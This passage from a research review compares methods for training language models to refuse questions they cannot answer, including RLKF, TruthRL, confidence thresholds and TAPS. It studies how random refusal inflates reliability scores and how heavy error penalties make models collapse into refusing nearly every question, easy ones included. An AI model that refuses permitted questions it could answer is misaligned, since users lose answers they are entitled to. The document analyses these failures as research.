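The default reliability score weights truthfulness by the answer rate, so the weight differs between models. The table compares it with the same score when the weight is fixed at 0.5 for every model. The fixed-weight scores were calculated for this report from the published accuracy and truthfulness figures.

| Model | Arithmetic, default | Arithmetic, fixed 0.5 | GSM8K, default | GSM8K, fixed 0.5 |
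|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.2 | 57.3 | 20.8 | 44.6 |
| RLKF | 56.5 | 60.0 | 41.5 | 38.3 |
| Refuses everything | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

The ranking of RLKF and fine-tuning reverses on both tests. With the fixed weight, RLKF wins on arithmetic, where it makes far fewer errors, and loses on GSM8K, where the fine-tuned model says almost nothing. At 0.5 an error cancels out a correct answer, so any model that is wrong more often than right does worse than one that refuses everything. RLKF falls into that category on GSM8K. (The paper itself reports two arithmetic scores for the cautious prompt, 48.8 and 46.6. The second is what a fixed weight of 0.5 gives.)

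The weight of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the right weight depends on how much a refusal is worth to the user compared with a correct answer. If a refusal is worth very little, the original model without a system prompt is best. Once the weight exceeds the trained model's precision, a model that always refuses is better than the trained model. By this report's calculation, RLKF beats both alternatives for weights between 0.08 and 0.73 on arithmetic and between 0.30 and 0.73 on TriviaQA. On GSM8K the range is only 0.19 to 0.30, so few users would have much reason to want the trained model for those problems.

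The default score gives a bonus for answering about half the questions, so refusing at random can raise it. Ma and colleagues, some of whom work in the same laboratory as Xu and Yu, describe a model that answers every question and gets half of them right, for a score of 50. If it then refuses a fifth of the questions at random, it gets 40% right and 40% wrong, and its score rises to 56 even though it is no better at recognizing which questions it can answer. They show that random refusal raises the score of any model that starts by answering everything, as long as the share refused is smaller than the original error rate.

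Most of RLKF's gain on GSM8K comes from refusing more often. RLKF raised the default score from 26.2 to 41.5, but the original model would have scored 38.8 if it had refused questions at random until it answered as few as the trained model. Fewer than 3 of the 15 points gained therefore come from better choices about which questions to refuse. On arithmetic, random refusal would have reached only 41.2, so nearly all of the rise to 56.5 reflects better choices. The random-refusal scores are again this report's own estimates.

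Other combined scores have a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used prompts to vary how often five models refused SimpleQA questions. The benchmark's F-score, which combines accuracy and precision, changed considerably even though the models' knowledge had not. Pan and colleagues instead propose a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index was more stable than the F-score for all five models, though it still shifted noticeably for Gemma 3 12B.

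Estimating the index takes a second run in which the model must answer the questions it refused, which Xu and colleagues did not do.

### The comparison with GPT-4o

Xu and colleagues claim that GPT-4o is less reliable than their trained model on harder tasks, which is true if "reliable" means truthful in the paper's sense. GPT-4o refused no multiplication problems and got about half of them wrong, so its truthfulness was 49.8%, compared with 98.3% for the RLKF-trained model. On division, GPT-4o scored 82.2% and the RLKF-trained model scored 91.3%.

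The paper's own reliability score gives the opposite result. GPT-4o scores 49.8 on multiplication and 82.2 on division, against 47.8 and 50.4 for the trained model. The multiplication scores are close partly because of how Xu and colleagues appear to have calculated them. Their scores for each operation match the formula only if the weight is the trained model's answer rate on the whole test, 43.8%, rather than its answer rate on that operation. Its answer rate on multiplication is 10.1%, and using that as the weight would lower its score from 47.8 to about 17.5, by this report's calculation.

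With a fixed weight of 0.5, the trained model would score slightly higher than GPT-4o on multiplication (53.4 against 49.8) and much lower on division (55.0 against 82.0). Someone who can check a product with a calculator would probably prefer GPT-4o, which gets six times as many right. The trained model is safer for users who can't check the answer, if they can accept that it declines nine multiplication questions out of ten.

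## Do later reward schemes or confidence thresholds work better than RLKF?

Both probably work better than RLKF. When another group reran RLKF on newer models, a simpler reward scheme called TruthRL produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Confidence thresholds, which withhold an answer when its estimated chance of being right is too low, can be about as good as TruthRL at separating questions to answer from questions to refuse. They also let a developer change the answer rate after training. The evidence that thresholds beat RLKF is less direct, because the best threshold studies did not include RLKF.

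### Rewarding the outcome directly

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained reward model with a large language model that checks each reply against a reference answer. Each reply earns 1, 0 or −1, the same reward scheme that did poorly as a baseline in Xu and colleagues' tests. TruthRL differs from that baseline mainly in its checker and its training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

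Unlike PPO, GRPO does not need to predict a reply's score, because the model replies to the same question several times and the algorithm compares each reply with the rest of the group. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. TruthRL keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty.

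If a group of four contains one correct answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the average reward is −0.25 and the refusal's advantage is 0.30. If it instead contains two correct answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25 and the refusal's advantage is −0.30. A refusal therefore has a positive advantage whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Nobody has to label the question as known or unknown beforehand, and the comparison adjusts as the model improves. RLKF's rule for checkable questions favors refusal in far fewer cases.

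Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. Their score is accuracy minus error rate, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. This is the reliability score with its weight fixed at 0.5, rescaled to run from −100 to 100. The table gives averages over the four sets, as percentages of all questions.

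| Model and setting | Method | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | Prompting | 22.7 | 61.4 | −38.7 |
| | RLKF | 16.5 | 39.1 | −22.6 |
| | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama, no retrieval | Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 |
| | RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | −9.8 |
| | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, retrieval | Prompting | 38.6 | 46.5 | −7.9 |
| | RLKF | 31.3 | 18.7 | 12.6 |
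| | TruthRL | 37.6 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama, retrieval | Prompting | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| | RLKF | 37.0 | 35.4 | 1.6 |
| | TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

TruthRL gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF in all four settings, so it comes out ahead however heavily errors are penalized. RLKF still scores higher than both prompting and ordinary RLHF in every setting. Without retrieval, though, much of its gain over prompting comes from refusing more. If the prompted Qwen model had refused at random until it answered as few questions as the RLKF version, its score would have risen from −38.7 to about −26, most of the way to RLKF's −22.6. With retrieval, random refusal would account for only 3 or 4 points of RLKF's 18 to 21 point gain.

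It is hard to judge whether the rerun tested RLKF fairly. The appendices of *TruthRL* describe how Wei and colleagues trained several other baselines, but not how they built RLKF's preference pairs, how many answers they sampled or how they trained its reward model. A weak reimplementation could explain part of the gap.

Outdated preference pairs could explain another part. Wei and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. If all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong, their pairs ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. Otherwise, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. For Llama with retrieval, a fixed set of pairs gave an average score of −10.1. Rebuilding the pairs from the current model after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

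Adding knowledge-boundary labels to TruthRL did not help either. In this variant, if all 256 sampled answers to a question had been wrong, a refusal earned 1 and any other reply earned −1. The average score for Llama with retrieval fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that training moved the boundary, so labels fixed beforehand no longer matched it. The labels did help when the basic reward treated refusals and errors alike, raising the score from 4.5 to 11.7. They seem to add little when the reward already separates refusals from errors, which would weaken the case for RLKF, whose main idea is to measure the boundary first.

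The results depend heavily on the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model refused about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A rule can easily reject a good answer because of its wording. In one of their examples, the reference answer is a sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won a particular Grammy, and the model's answer is 0. If enough good answers lose a point this way, the model scores best by refusing.

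Xu and colleagues' three-valued baseline also used rules to sort replies, so misgrading may be one reason it did poorly. This is only a possibility, because rules work better on numbers than on sentences, and the baseline still answered about 60% of the arithmetic test.

TruthRL also passed a modest transfer test that Xu and colleagues did not run on RLKF. After the model was trained on CRAG alone, its error rate on GSM8K fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. But it refused only 2.7% of the problems, so the test mainly shows that training on factual questions did not harm its arithmetic.

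Large commercial models still guessed often in the same tests. With retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 28.3% of questions wrongly and refused only about 7%, while its o3 answered 32.7% wrongly and refused fewer than 1%. Both models, released in 2025, scored well because they got about two thirds of the questions right.

The Shanghai laboratory has since pursued reliability in other ways. *Reducing tool hallucination via reliability alignment* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that call external tools. Zheng, Xu and colleagues published *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling* at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling.

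### Leaving the decision to a threshold

Xu and colleagues compared RLKF with several confidence thresholds in their appendix. The strongest threshold method refuses when five sampled answers agree too little. It had a higher default reliability score than RLKF on arithmetic (62.3 against 56.5) and on GSM8K (44.6 against 41.5), but it needs ten times as much computation because each of the five answers takes a second step to extract. On GSM8K it got more questions right and fewer wrong. On arithmetic it got more right (37.9% against 31.9%) but also more wrong (20.1% against 11.9%), and RLKF scores slightly higher there when the reliability score's weight is fixed at 0.5.

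Methods that take less work than RLKF had lower default scores. One uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words to decide when to refuse. Xu and colleagues chose one cut-off using 100 arithmetic questions and another using 100 GSM8K problems. With the arithmetic cut-off, the model refused only about 1% of GSM8K problems and got 75% wrong. With the GSM8K cut-off, it refused 65% of the arithmetic questions and got 21% right, well below RLKF's 32%. Developers therefore have to reset the cut-off for each kind of question.

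Differences in answer rate distort these comparisons too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, remove the problem by adjusting the threshold until both methods have the same answer rate. They then split the error rate among the given answers, $r$, into parts:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

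Here $c$ is the answer rate, and $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ measures improvement in answering. It is the number of wrong answers that training made right, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures improvement in refusing. It is the share of refusals that fall on questions the starting model got wrong.

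For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it refuses 50 of the 100, including 45 it had gotten wrong. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 90%, and 15 of the 50 remaining answers (30%) are wrong. If training also corrects a net 3 of those answers, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 6% and the error rate falls to 24%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals fell on questions that the starting model got wrong. For a semantic entropy threshold applied to the starting model, the figure was 84.6%, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to refuse. Its advantage was in $G_{\text{ans}}$, which averaged 5.1% because TruthRL had learned to answer more questions correctly, whereas a threshold leaves the answers unchanged.

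How well a confidence threshold works depends on the quality of the confidence estimate. Semantic entropy needed ten extra samples per question. The average probability of the answer's words takes almost no extra computation, but only 59.5% of the refusals based on it were well placed. A probe on the model's activations takes less computation than semantic entropy and gave almost the same average error rate at TruthRL's answer rates (31.5% against 31.3%). However, the probe must first be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

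If better answering is the source of the advantage, a developer can train for that alone and add a threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to the trained model. In 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL at equal answer rates, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That average depends heavily on Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. TAPS was ahead by 5 points on that model and marginally behind on the other two. Overall, TAPS seems to roughly match TruthRL, and it keeps the answer rate adjustable.

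They did not test RLKF, but their split between answering better and choosing refusals well suggests that RLKF would struggle with the first. It lowered accuracy in all three of Xu and colleagues' tests, so any benefit must come mainly from refusing the right questions.

Another option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. Terven and colleagues kept Qwen3-14B fixed and trained a small add-on to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, using 8,000 of the model's own graded answers. Compared with a threshold on the model's own estimate that its answer was true, the add-on raised the average answer rate on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

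The same study also tried four versions of reinforcement learning, three times each. The differences between versions changed direction from run to run, and none was statistically clear. The best version answered 27.6% of TriviaQA questions and got 22.1% of those wrong, which is worse than the selector on both counts. But each run used only 504 training questions, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

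The selector transferred poorly to a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open, where 43% of the answers it let through were wrong and it scored slightly below a system that always refuses. Strict grading explains some of this, since a partial human review found many correct answers marked wrong, but even the corrected score was not above zero. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same question set each time, so their results do not show whether a probe would transfer better.

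### Why a reward does not reliably set the refusal rate

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found that refusals change fairly abruptly as the penalty for errors in a three-valued reward rises, although in principle they should increase gradually. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with four different penalties. Before training, the model refused 2% of problems and got about 70% of its answers right.

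| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.9, the model kept answering because training raised its accuracy on the problems it answered past 75% within 40 steps, so answering still scored higher on average than refusing. At 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the 90% required. A model that could tell its easy problems from its hard ones would still have answered the easy ones, but this model refused every test problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Bottman and Oblomkov tried no penalty between 2.9 and 9.4, so some value in that range may produce a moderate refusal rate.

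Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for this kind of collapse. Let $a$ be the model's probability of answering a question instead of refusing, and let $v = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$. In the simplest case, where each question has its own $v$, training changes it at a rate

$$\dot v = a(1-a)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

where $m$ is the expected reward for answering, $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The second term in the brackets pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But the factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both terms, and it shrinks from 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5 to about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.001. Once the model almost never answers, neither the reward nor the KL penalty has much power to make it start again.

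If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would still end up answering roughly the right ones. In practice, all questions share the same network, so training it to refuse many hard questions also lowers $v$ for easy ones. The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, which is when a developer would want the penalty to work.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability stayed at 1.000. For a 7B model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000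 steps.

Che and colleagues designed the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and the model chose whether to answer or refuse with its first word, so free-form refusals may behave differently. TruthRL did not collapse in its main experiments. Che and colleagues point to its low penalty of 1 and suggest that its training questions were easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing. The near-total refusal under TruthRL's rule-based checker is consistent with this explanation, because a checker that rejects good answers lowers the expected reward for answering.

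GRPO adds a further complication, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty a developer has chosen. Take a group of eight replies with seven refusals and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer among seven refusals gets +2.65. When answers are rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer had in mind. (Bottman and Oblomkov left out this division, so it cannot explain their result.)

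The same cancellation may explain an odd result from Zhang and colleagues, who kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for refusing. When a refusal earned −1, the same as an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its answer rate dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed little. In a group containing only errors and refusals, GRPO computes the same advantages whether the two rewards differ by 0.1 or by 1. However, the refusal rate changed more gradually in Wei and colleagues' own test on CRAG with retrieval, rising from 15% to 24% to 34% as the refusal reward went from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5.

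Che and colleagues recommend taking refusal out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and the developer applies a threshold afterwards. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their experiments is

$$2Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The last term is smallest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. The first term is needed because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could score well by giving wrong answers to hard questions and reporting a confidence of 0. With this reward, the 1.5B model's answer rate at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A linear probe supplied the confidence, so it remains untested whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.
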